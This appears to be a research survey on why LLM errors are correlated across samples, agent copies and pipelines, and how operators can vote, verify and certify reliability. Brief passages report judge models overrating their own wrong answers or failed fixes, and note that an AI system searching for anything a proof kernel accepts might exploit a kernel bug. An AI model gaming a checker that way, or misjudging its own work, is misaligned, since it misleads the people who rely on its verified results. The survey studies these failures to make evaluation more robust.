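Models that reason at length before answering make fewer errors, but the errors they make are more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this on two Qwen3 models that let users turn reasoning on or off without changing the weights. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on MATH-500, the probability of a match rose from 30% to 49%. On average, though, the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples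 were right fell from 37% to 14%.

The two effects roughly cancelled out on MATH-500. Voting over eight samples closed about a quarter of the gap between single-sample accuracy and a perfect score, for four models with reasoning and for four without. Althoubi also tried seven ways of giving more weight to confident samples, in 280 combinations of method, model and test, but none reliably did better than a plain vote.

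### Agreement as a sign of confidence

Some systems use agreement among samples to decide which answers to accept and which to send to a person or a stronger model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants on a graduate course had drawn from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question in each run. Agreement predicted correctness only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59.

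The largest of the three models gave the most consistent answers but was not more accurate. In 77% of cases on GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached this level of agreement in 62% of cases, and the shared answer was wrong in 36% of those. The participants did not record the exact model versions, but in a smaller rerun with fixed versions, GPT-4.1 was again more consistent without being more accurate. Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step made agreement a better sign of correctness, lowering the error rate among its high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%.

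Samples can agree on a wrong answer without influencing one another. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used some runs to estimate how often a model gives each answer to a question. They then simulated independent draws with those frequencies and compared them with a held-out run. In ten tests on five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement found when the vote was wrong. For the GPT-4.1 models, it reproduced 81% to 93% of that agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. The GPT-4.1 data came from Ding's participants, who wrote their own prompts, and differences between those prompts may explain the rest.

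Counting agreement is harder when answers are sentences, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested across many kinds of question, deals with this. The method draws about ten answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. If p_i is the share of the probability in group i, the semantic entropy is

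−Σ p_i × ln(p_i).

Semantic entropy is zero when every answer has the same meaning, 0.61 when the answers split 70–30 between two meanings, and higher when they are spread over many. A high value is a sign that the model's answer depends largely on chance.

Farquhar and colleagues measured how well semantic entropy identifies wrong answers using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning value than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for a version based on exact wording. They state that it does not help when a model is systematically wrong. In the example with two kinds of question, the entropy is 0.61 for both, so it cannot separate the misconceptions from the rest.

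Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this weakness in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They collected questions on which a model's default answer was wrong and 15 further samples all had the same meaning. Semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on these repeated errors across four models and two sets of questions, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors.

Larger models made fewer unstable errors but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more. Repeated errors, which sampling cannot expose, therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models. Many of them seem specific to one model. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one, though this may be partly because Llama is more capable.

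### Changing the temperature

Builders can try to make samples less alike by raising the temperature. A higher temperature makes less likely tokens more common but does not change which token is most likely at each step, so the model's most common answer may stay the same. When *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) tested higher temperatures on models giving numerical ratings, the effective number of different ratings usually grew by less than 0.5.

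Mixing temperatures can help when an external check is available. Wu and colleagues drew 1,024 samples at each of 12 temperatures, plus one at zero. Across four small models and five tests, this raised the share of problems solved at least once by an average of 7.3 percentage points over 1,024 samples at a single temperature. Much of this comparison is between unequal numbers of samples, so the extra samples may explain some of the gain. But on AIME 2025, increasing the samples at one temperature from 1,024 to 13,312 solved no more problems, while spreading samples over the temperatures solved 6.7 points more, or two extra problems out of 30.

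Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, calculated the best possible mix of temperatures for four models on three tests and found a smaller advantage. The mix beat any fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of samples, but choosing a single temperature to suit the number of samples recovered much of that gain. Both studies measured whether at least one sample was right, so neither shows that mixing temperatures improves a vote.

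### Changing the prompt or persona

Another approach is to give each sample different instructions. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tried this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in a competition with 50 olympiad-level maths problems. A plain vote among eight attempts solved 39.3 problems on average, or 79%, compared with about 69% for a single attempt.

Three mixes that replaced some of the eight identical prompts with others, such as "work backwards" or "try small cases first", scored 40, 40 and 38. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 should have made varied prompts more useful, but an even mix of four prompts scored 36, while the usual prompt scored 38. The unchanged system scored between 34 and 42 over 21 runs, so these results make a large benefit unlikely but cannot rule out a small one.

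Nitarach's explanation is that random sampling had already made the errors independent, since the estimated correlations were all negative. The negative estimates are no evidence of this, because the formula used gives −1/(N − 1) whenever N attempts include both right and wrong answers. This flaw does not affect the scores or the finding that at least one of 20 attempts was right on about 45.5 problems. That finding suggests that choosing better among answers could help more than new prompts.

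*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that checking proofs with 12 different prompts was more accurate than using the best single prompt 12 times, but merging all 12 into one long prompt lost the benefit. Varying the prompt may help more in checking than in solving because each checking prompt can direct the model to a different kind of mistake, while a new strategy for solving a problem may just be a worse one.

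It can also help to have one model answer a question under several interpretations and then take a vote. *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025) tested this on three sets of questions, and the vote usually did about as well as the best single interpretation, or better. Votes among different models mostly did better than the worst model in the group but not as well as the best.

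Personas, which tell the model to answer as a particular kind of person, have a less certain effect, though they clearly change the model's opinions. In *More Is Not More* (2026), a one-sentence description of an occupation widened the range of opinions in all seven models tested. In most of them, it produced more than half the widening that much fuller descriptions did. The study did not measure whether the answers were right.

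*Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) measured accuracy on judgments of how similar stories are. Votes among one model's personas were more accurate than almost every individual persona. The kind of persona that did worst individually produced the better vote, as one would expect if those personas' errors were less alike. But beating individual personas does not show that using personas helps more than repeated sampling with one prompt would.

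In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), one model played a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert, each judging whether evidence supported a claim. Over all the datasets, the advocate's and expert's errors had a φ of 0.86, so their two votes gave little more information than one. The sceptic's errors were less correlated with the advocate's, with a φ of 0.52 overall, and 0.29 and 0.38 on two of the harder datasets. However, the system took a majority vote before the sceptic could use its veto, so the other two could decide the result by agreeing.

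Agents can also give different written reasoning but nearly identical answers. In *I Ran Five Diverse AI Agents Against Five Clones for 14 Nights* (Jozefiak, 2026), five agents with different roles and five identical ones, all running on Claude Opus 5, predicted which online posts would become popular. On the first night, the varied agents gave very different explanations, but their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.96 among the identical agents. On 26 of the 30 posts, their probabilities were within 0.05 of each other. By the end, the varied agents had a slightly lower forecasting error, but a constant forecast did as well as either group, which Jozefiak blames on a base rate that was wrong by a factor of 15. The experiment therefore does not show that variety improved the agents' judgment.

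Builders can also vary what the model sees. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model to identify members of the public in recordings of council meetings, giving it three kinds of input that included different sets of examples. The three versions were 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% accurate, and a majority vote was 87.7% accurate. The study describes this as consistent with weakly correlated errors. But a vote among three independent classifiers with those accuracies would be right 94.3% of the time, so the actual vote improved on the versions' average accuracy by only about a quarter as much as an independent vote would have.

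## Two copies of one model working in sequence

In most pipelines, the second agent starts from the first one's output, whereas the samples in a vote all start from the same question. The two agents can therefore also fail together because the second inherits the first one's error. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) illustrates this with a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer working in sequence, each receiving only the text from the step before. The researcher gives a company's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. None of the later agents challenges the figure because none has the company's accounts, and running the reviewer on a different model would not give it the accounts.

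Inherited errors and shared blind spots can also reinforce each other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents built on one model are less able to correct a wrong input, because they tend to share the weakness that produced it. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested how much the shared model matters by changing one agent's model and keeping the rest of the pipeline the same.

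### The missions and the three pairs

The researchers recorded their predictions, sample sizes and method of analysis in their code repository before generating the main results. Each mission was a small retail or financial task, such as adding up an order, applying a refund policy or screening a transaction against a watchlist. Every agent had a "contract", a list of rules for its work. Ordinary code, with no model involved, checked whether the agent had followed the rules, and an agent failed if it broke any hard rule.

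In the main arrangement, one agent handed its output to another, and a mission succeeded only if both met their contracts. The first agent always ran on Mistral Small 24B, a mid-sized open model. The second ran on the same model, on the smaller Ministral 8B from the same vendor, or on Google's Gemma 3 12B. Each pair ran 6,000 missions, 18,000 in total. The temperature was 0.2, and answers were limited to 160 tokens.

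The researchers also ran two smaller sets of missions without a handoff. In one, two agents received the mission separately, and the system succeeded if either kept its contract. In the other, three agents worked separately, and at least two had to succeed. The researchers changed the model for only one of the three agents and kept the other two on Mistral Small as a control pair. If something besides the model had changed between runs, such as the mix of tasks or the provider's servers, the control pair's results should have changed too.

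### Changing the model and changing the vendor

| Second agent in the handoff | First agent fails | Second agent fails | Both fail | Overlap | Log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B (same model) | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 90% | 6.66 |
| Ministral 8B (same vendor) | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 74% | 4.88 |
| Gemma 3 12B (different vendor) | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 79% | 4.67 |

At least one of the two copies of Mistral Small failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 2,177 of those. Both failed on 36.3% of all missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent. Either substitute lowered the log odds ratio by about 2, and the difference was also statistically significant in the arrangements without a handoff.

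The practical gain was smaller than that suggests. When the first agent failed, a second copy of it kept its contract 8% of the time, compared with 13% for Gemma and 3% for Ministral.

The control pair's overlap was stable, as expected, at 83%, 84% and 85% in the three versions, and none of 15 statistical comparisons showed a significant change. A general drift between runs is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the control pair was in the three-agent arrangement, so it was not a direct check on the handoff runs.

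The researchers had predicted that failures would become less alike as the partner changed from the same model to another model from the same vendor, and then to one from a different vendor. On the measure they had registered, the association fell from 0.43 to 0.36 and then rose to 0.38. After seeing this, they switched to the log odds ratio and disclosed the switch. The registered kind of measure makes a weak partner look more independent than it is, as the background section explained. The log odds ratio was only 0.21 lower for Gemma than for Ministral, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers concluded that vendor identity did not reliably matter once the models differed.

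That conclusion may be slightly too strong. The different-vendor pair had the lower log odds ratio in all three arrangements, by 0.21, 0.50 and 0.48. In the arrangement with two separate agents, the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero (0.05 to 0.94). A small benefit from changing vendor is therefore plausible, but the experiment used only one substitute from each vendor, so it provides little evidence about vendors in general.

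Changing the model also changed how capable the second agent was, which the researchers call the most serious threat to their interpretation. The problem is clearest with Ministral, which failed much more often. Gemma's failure rate was almost the same as Mistral Small's, so a difference in failure rates is less likely to explain Gemma's lower association. But a second agent's failure rate partly reflects the input it receives, so similar rates do not prove similar ability.

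### Inherited errors and common weaknesses

When one agent hands its work to another, their failures can overlap heavily even if they share no weakness, because a bad input from the first can make the second fail even when its own work is sound. The arrangements without a handoff remove this cause of overlap. The next table compares log odds ratios, some calculated from the published differences between pairs.

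| Models in the pair | Handoff | Two separate agents | Three separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 6.66 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Same vendor | 4.88 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Different vendor | 4.67 | 2.9 | 3.2 |

Two copies of Mistral Small that never saw each other's work still had a log odds ratio of about 5, and an overlap of 83% in the three-agent arrangement. Inherited errors therefore can't explain most of the overlap. The log odds ratios with a handoff are 1.1 to 1.8 higher, but this is only a rough indication of what passing work along adds, because the arrangements used different missions. Bhardwaj and colleagues do not try to separate the overlap due to inherited errors from the overlap due to using the same model.

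In the arrangements without a handoff, using the same model adds between 1.2 and 2.1 to the log odds ratio. The ratio is still around 3 between different models that had no contact. This could be because some missions are harder for every model. If two models each failed on 85% of the hardest 40% of missions and on 8% of the rest, and their failures were otherwise independent, the log odds ratio would be 2.8. Weaknesses common to many small models could have the same effect, as could a mistake in the scoring code, since every agent faced the same rules.

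Another run gives more direct evidence that the input matters. The first agent ran on xAI's Grok 4.5, which failed on only 1.7% of missions, and the second on Mistral Small. Mistral Small failed on 5.9% of missions after Grok, compared with 37.2% after a copy of itself and about 39% when it worked separately in the three-agent arrangement. With a good input, it evidently succeeded on most of the missions it would have failed alone.

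For these tasks, improving the first agent improved the second agent's results far more than replacing the second agent did. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reports a similar result from Barrak's pipeline of planner, executor and critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

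The files an agent inherits can also make it safer. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a relay between two copies of one agent working on a computer through typed commands. The first took up to seven steps, and the second continued from the files the first left behind, without access to its conversation. The second agent broke the safety policy in 11.5% of relays, compared with 17.8% of runs when it started from a clean workspace. When it started from saved copies of the handed-over workspace, the rate was about 11.8%. Yet both agents broke the policy in the same relay four times as often as would be expected if their violations were independent.

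Agents can also fail together when they all receive the same faulty information. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *More Agents, More Reliable?* that adding more copies of the final agent does not solve this problem, because every copy receives the same error from the step before and a vote among them cannot remove it. New outside information can help. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how errors passed between agents in question-answering systems built on Qwen models, and used the results to choose which agent should receive retrieved evidence. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points compared with no retrieval.

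An inherited error may be only part of the cause of a failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs back to where they went wrong. The typical error passed through five recorded steps before its effect became visible. In 26 of the runs, a second fault with a separate cause also contributed, so fixing the first might not have been enough.

### Pairs that rarely fail

Mistral Small failed on more than a third of the missions, a failure rate few businesses would accept for work like refunds and watchlist checks. The researchers say they did not test whether the effect would be the same size for the strongest models.

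The results of the run pairing Grok with Mistral Small are only partly conclusive. The two models came from different vendors, but their log odds ratio was 7.31, the highest in the experiment and above that of the two copies of Mistral Small. However, both agents failed on 33 missions, Mistral Small alone failed on 80, and Grok never failed alone, so the overlap was only 29%.

The high log odds ratio rests on very little data. Because Grok never failed alone, the ordinary calculation would divide by zero, so the researchers added a half to each count. If Mistral Small had recovered from one of Grok's 33 failures, the result would have been 6.2, below the same-model figure. Bhardwaj and colleagues rightly refuse to rank the pairs on this basis. The experiment did not include two copies of a model as reliable as Grok, the comparison an operator of a good system would most want to see.

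### What an operator can certify

An operator may need to state how reliable a whole pipeline is, often from tests of its parts. The simplest method is to multiply the parts' success rates. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (2026), Bhardwaj's earlier framework, does this. It assumes that once a handoff is valid, the second agent's success does not depend on how the first did its work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists the reliability of sequential agents among the field's open theoretical problems.

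Whether it is safe to multiply the agents' success rates depends on the second agent's role. In the same-model handoff, the agents succeeded on 60.6% and 62.9% of missions. Multiplying these rates gives 38%, but both agents succeeded on 59.7% of missions. When every step must work, the product underestimates the chain's reliability, because fewer missions fail in total when the agents fail on the same ones. The chain of two copies was slightly more reliable than the one with Gemma, in which both agents succeeded on 58.3% of missions.

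Assuming independence is dangerous when the second agent serves as a backup. With the same failure rates, independence would imply that at least one of the two agents succeeds on 85% of missions, but the actual figure was 64%. A backup or reviewer is useful because it might succeed where the first agent fails, and multiplying the failure rates overestimates how often that happens.

An operator who wants to assume nothing about how failures line up can use the Fréchet bounds. If m parts have success rates p₁ to pₘ, the probability that all of them succeed is at least

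max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)).

The rate at which all the parts succeed together is at most the lowest of their individual rates. With four parts that each succeed on 75% of missions, that rate could be anywhere from 0 to 75%. It could be 0 because each part might fail on a different quarter of the missions. This range is too wide to be much use.

Recording the type of task can narrow the possible range for the rate of joint violations. For example, if two agents each break a rule on 70% of risky tasks, both must break it on at least 40% of them. Zhao and colleagues narrowed the range for their relay to between 3.1% and 11.5%, using only the two agents' separate records and the risk class of each task.

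Bhardwaj and colleagues instead measure how often groups of parts succeed together. Suppose three parts each succeed on 60% of missions, and each pair succeeds together on 46.5%. The missions where the first part succeeds then include 46.5% of all missions where the second also succeeds, and 46.5% where the third does. These two sets of missions must overlap by at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33 percentage points, so all three parts succeed on at least 33% of missions. The lower bound from the individual success rates alone would be zero.

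For larger groups, a linear program does this by finding the lowest or highest value that a set of constraints allows. Four parts have 16 possible patterns of success and failure. The program finds the lowest probability that all four succeed, across every assignment of probabilities to these patterns that fits the measured rates, allowing for sampling error.

The researchers applied it to 717 missions that four copies of Mistral Small had each attempted. They calculated from the success rates of single agents and pairs that all four copies must have succeeded on at least 25% of the missions. Adding the rates for groups of three raised this minimum to 41%. The actual figure was 53%.

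Much of the remaining gap comes from sampling error in 14 separate measurements. If the team has already run all four agents on the same missions, it can count how often they all succeeded. A standard 95% lower bound on that success rate would be about 50%, which is higher than the program's floor. The program is more useful when a team has tested some parts of a system together but never the whole system. The number of patterns doubles with each additional part, so the method becomes impractical for long pipelines.

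### Why more data can make a certificate worse

A common alternative is to fit a statistical model of the dependence. In the one-factor Gaussian copula, for instance, a single hidden influence, such as mission difficulty, raises or lowers every part's chance of success together. For the three parts in the example above, this model fits the single and paired success rates exactly and gives a 39.2% probability that all three succeed.

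But the same measured rates are compatible with a true value of 33.0%. As data accumulate, the estimate settles on 39.2% and its margin of error shrinks. If the true value is 33.0%, the interval may still extend below it when there are few missions, but lies entirely above it when there are many. More data reduce the sampling error but cannot correct a wrong assumption about how the three parts fail together.

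In simulations of this case, a lower bound meant to hold 95% of the time held in 36% of trials with 250 missions and in 1% of trials with 2,000. When the fitted model was correct, the bound held in 94% to 96% of trials. The single and paired success rates were the same in both cases, so the operator could not have detected the problem from those data. The linear program's floor held in every trial.

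### Voters, repeated checks and updates

The handoff experiment does not cover systems in which the component that combines the answers can itself fail. Tunctürk and colleagues include this possibility in their calculation for a majority vote among three agents. If v is the voter's failure rate and Φ is the probability that at least two agents fail, they estimate the system's failure rate as

v + (1 − v)Φ.

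The result cannot fall below v, however good the agents are. The researchers applied the formula to three different models reading hazard statements for nine chemicals from an official website. They estimated that the vote would fail on 3.6% to 6.2% of requests, compared with 0.05% to 3.6% for the best model alone. The vote failed once in the recorded runs, after a lost connection left only two models to vote and one of them omitted a hazard.

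Their calculation also includes an adjustable share of failures that affect all three agents at once. Raising this share from zero to its maximum increased the upper estimate only from 6.2% to 7.2%. The adjustment may understate the risk because it applies only to the best agent's failures. It leaves out any tendency of the two weaker agents to fail together while the best one succeeds, which is when they outvote it.

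Operators also tend to watch results as they arrive and stop testing when the results look good, which makes an ordinary confidence bound unreliable. Bhardwaj and colleagues use a test that stays valid however often the operator looks. To test whether a system succeeds more than 80% of the time, for example, the operator starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.125 after each success and halves it after each failure. For a system that succeeds exactly 80% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. A better system can reach 20 with 26 successes in a row. The score reached 20 in 4.7% of 8,000 simulated sequences with a true success rate of 80%.

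The test allows any dependence between the agents, provided that the chance of success on the next mission, given the results so far, stays at or below 80% whenever the claim is false. The resulting certificate applies only to the tasks, model versions and arrangement that the operator tested. If the provider updates the model, the operator has to test the pipeline again.

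## One model as author and checker of mathematical proofs

In the handoff experiment, a second copy of Mistral Small rarely succeeded after the first had failed, but its job was to continue the work, not to look for mistakes in it. Mathematical proofs are a good way to test a model as a checker because experts or software can establish whether each step is right.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to revise their answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback. The models struggled to correct themselves, and their accuracy sometimes fell because they changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

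### Errors in a model's own text

A model may leave a mistake alone because it doesn't know any better, or because it doesn't use what it knows. To separate these explanations, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same mistake in two places. In one version it was in a user's message, and the model replied. In the other it was in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. The mistakes ranged from giving 1 + 1 as 3 to faulty steps in longer solutions. Tsui defines the blind spot as

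1 − (accuracy after a mistake in the model's own text) / (accuracy after the same mistake in the user's message).

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the mistake is in the user's text, but 20% of the time when it is in its own, its blind spot is 75%, the relative drop in accuracy. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. These models often failed to correct mistakes in their own text that they could correct in the user's.

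Tsui attributes this blind spot to training data. The median answer in the usual collections of example answers contains no expressions such as "wait" or "hold on", while the median answer in two large collections written by reasoning models contains 30 to 170. Adding "Wait" after the mistake cut the blind spot by 89.3%, and reasoning models had almost no blind spot even without it.

These figures come from planted mistakes. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made themselves and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This result is more useful to someone building a pipeline, and it suggests that presenting a model's work as someone else's helps it catch only a small share of its real errors.

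Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, also planted errors in models' reasoning, but found that a range of open models, including some without special training in long reasoning, corrected them robustly. The two results are partly compatible because Tsui's measure is a ratio. A model can correct many of its own errors and still have a blind spot if it corrects even more of the user's.

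Attributing a piece of work to someone else may not help if the argument itself sways the model. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) tested a model by showing it its own earlier reasoning and answer along with new advice. Seeing a correct answer again protected the model from bad advice, whether the answer was presented as its own or as another participant's. But seeing a wrong answer again also stopped the model from accepting a good correction.

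### The Olympiad pipeline

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school students six problems over two days and requires a full proof for each. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a same-model pipeline for the 2025 problems, without web search, code or other tools. It has six steps:

1. The model writes a proof. Its prompt asks for rigour and tells it to report a partial result rather than guess.
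2. The model reviews its draft and tries to improve it.
3. The same model, now prompted as a strict grader, checks every step and writes a bug report. It separates critical errors, which break the argument, from gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the justification is incomplete.
4. Optionally, the model reviews the bug report and removes complaints that are wrong.
5. The model revises the proof and sends it back to step 3.
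6. The pipeline accepts a proof that passes the verifier five times out of five, and rejects one that keeps showing serious problems.

The pipeline solved five of the six problems, or 83% (the paper gives 85.7%), with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the same five with xAI's Grok-4 and with OpenAI's GPT-5. The evaluation project MathArena had each model write 32 proofs per problem and choose its best one for human graders. Gemini scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. The models also judged their own work in that test, so the pipeline's advantage must come from how it checks and revises proofs, or from the extra computation.

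Extra computation probably explains part of the improvement. Gemini could use at most 32,768 tokens of reasoning per request, and it nearly always ran out while writing the first draft. Step 2 gave it a second allowance, so some of the improvement may come from finishing the work rather than from finding mistakes. Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure as many times as they needed, and they report no results without the verifier. In their first experiments, they also suggested that Gemini use induction for one problem and analytic geometry for another. They later solved both without hints, using more computation.

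A test on a university competition is better evidence, because MathArena ran it independently and the competition took place after Huang and Yang published their code. Gemini scored 94.5% with the pipeline, which would have placed third among 434 human contestants, and 57.7% without it, which would have placed 92nd.

The pipeline failed on the Olympiad's sixth problem, which concerned covering a grid with tiles, no matter which of the three models ran it. Gemini's attempted proof assumed that every tile lies wholly to the left or wholly to the right of the uncovered squares, but a tile can cross from one side to the other. Huang and Yang suggest having several models check each proof together, since one may catch an error that another misses, but they did not test this.

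### Why checking can succeed where solving fails

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. A completed Sudoku takes a minute to check, however long it took to solve. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured the benefit of checking for 37 models on nine sets of problems. They imagined a solver that keeps producing answers until a verifier accepts one, and defined

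verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right.

Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The verifier accepts 54% + 12% = 66% of all answers, and 82% of those are right, so keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy by 22 percentage points. If the verifier accepted 60% of wrong answers, the gain would fall to 9 points. Gains were larger for Sudoku, logic and mathematics than for factual questions, where checking an answer requires much the same knowledge as giving it.

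For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians spent more than 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 olympiad proofs written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model then checked its own proofs, and on all but a few problems, it judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as evidence that checking is easier than solving.

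This comparison, however, shows only that the models did better than a checker that approves everything, which would judge 60% of the steps correctly if 60% were right. Many weaker models in the study did little more than approve everything. GPT-5's results are more convincing. Its average accuracy on right and wrong steps, weighted equally, was 87% across the solutions of all three models.

Repeating the check can catch errors that the verifier misses at random. If a verifier misses an error 30% of the time and the checks are independent, the error gets through five checks only 0.2% of the time. But if a tenth of flawed proofs contain an error the model never detects, about 10% of flawed proofs will still pass. Requiring a proof to pass all five checks also rejects some correct proofs, since one that passes each check 90% of the time passes all five only 59% of the time. This is one reason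 the pipeline lets the model challenge the bug report and try again.

Pandit and colleagues found that a majority vote among up to 16 quick checks by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was hardly better than one check, while letting the model reason for longer raised its score from 60 to 71 out of 100. Huang and Yang use a stricter rule than a majority vote. A single objection blocks a proof, so the rule can catch an error that the model notices only occasionally. They say that their verifier seldom misses critical errors and that running it again usually catches those it does miss, but they give no figures.

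### A new context or a new model

The Olympiad verifier's prompt contains only the problem and the proof, so the verifier does not see the false starts and private reasoning behind the proof. This fresh context seems to remove the influence of the earlier conversation, but not the errors that the same model would make again from a clean start. A different model may notice those errors.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) kept the model the same and changed the context. Models wrote fixes for software bugs and rated whether the fixes were correct, and the researchers compared the ratings with test results. The table gives the AUROC, which measures how well the ratings separated working fixes from failing ones.

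| Where the model rated its own fix | AUROC |
|---|---|
| In a new conversation | 0.99 |
| In its next reply in the same conversation | 0.92 |
| In the same reply as the fix | 0.89 |

Ratings in the same conversation were less accurate mainly because the models overrated their own failed fixes. Telling a model that the work was its own had little effect. In a related test with insecure code, doing so in a new conversation typically changed the model's average rating by no more than half a point out of ten. A different model's ratings also reached 0.99, so in this test switching models added almost nothing beyond starting a new conversation.

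The effect was smaller in reviews of longer documents. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 documents (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and scored reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of complaints that were right. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, while a second review in the session that had produced the work scored 21.7%. But a single review in that original session scored 27.1%, which is not significantly worse than the fresh one. Song claimed an advantage for the fresh session over the single review in the paper's first version, but withdrew the claim in the updated version.

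A follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), added reviewers from other vendors. It used the same documents, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written according to the run logs. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one by Claude and one by another vendor's model together found 56.7%. But two reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the benefit may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different model. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, also a different model, did no better than Claude.

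This comparison is less reliable because Claude's reviews survive only as summaries written by the session that ran the experiment. Song also discarded one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files.

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, every verifier saw only the problem and the proposed answer, so an earlier conversation cannot explain differences between verifiers. Models gained least from checking themselves, somewhat more from checking related models, and most from checking models from other families. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers.

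The strongest model families gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Qwen3 models used phrases like "let me check" in 96% of their solutions and DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Lu and colleagues suggest that a separate check mostly repeats one the model has already made. The measure may exaggerate the contrast, though, because the gain can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. A strong model therefore has less room to improve its own answers than those of weaker models.

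*Verification Mirage* (2026) avoids this difficulty by looking only at wrong answers. Six models answered questions about medical images, and all six then judged every wrong answer under the same prompt. Every model accepted its own wrong answers more often than expected, even after the analysis accounted for how lenient each judge was and how easy each model's errors were to accept. This could be due to shared blind spots, a familiar style of answer, or self-preference (a judge model's tendency to score its own answers too highly).

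Capability is another possible confounder, which Tan and colleagues partly controlled for by comparing verifiers of similar size. They trained error detectors that used one model's internal signals to judge another model's answers. A detector based on a Llama model worked better on Qwen2.5-7B's answers than one based on a Qwen model of about the same size.

A model may miss errors in its own proofs because they are hard to spot in general, rather than because it wrote them. In Pandit and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own proofs than in the other models'. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's proofs, so Gemini's errors may have been harder to spot.

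### A proof checker instead of a model

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Those points determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check.

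*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a program called the kernel, which is external to the model, does this checking. It applies fixed rules to every step, so a persuasive but invalid argument fails just as an obvious mistake does.

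The day after the release, the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four requirements: the formal statement must be the Riemann hypothesis, the code must compile, the theorem it proves must be exactly that statement, and the proof must be valid. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that the theorem matched the formal statement.

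The kernel is software too, and earlier in 2026 its developers reported a bug that could have let it accept an invalid proof. An AI system that searches for anything the kernel will accept might find such a bug. The communities therefore ran several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. This resembles N-version programming, except that every checker had to accept the proof, not just a majority. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

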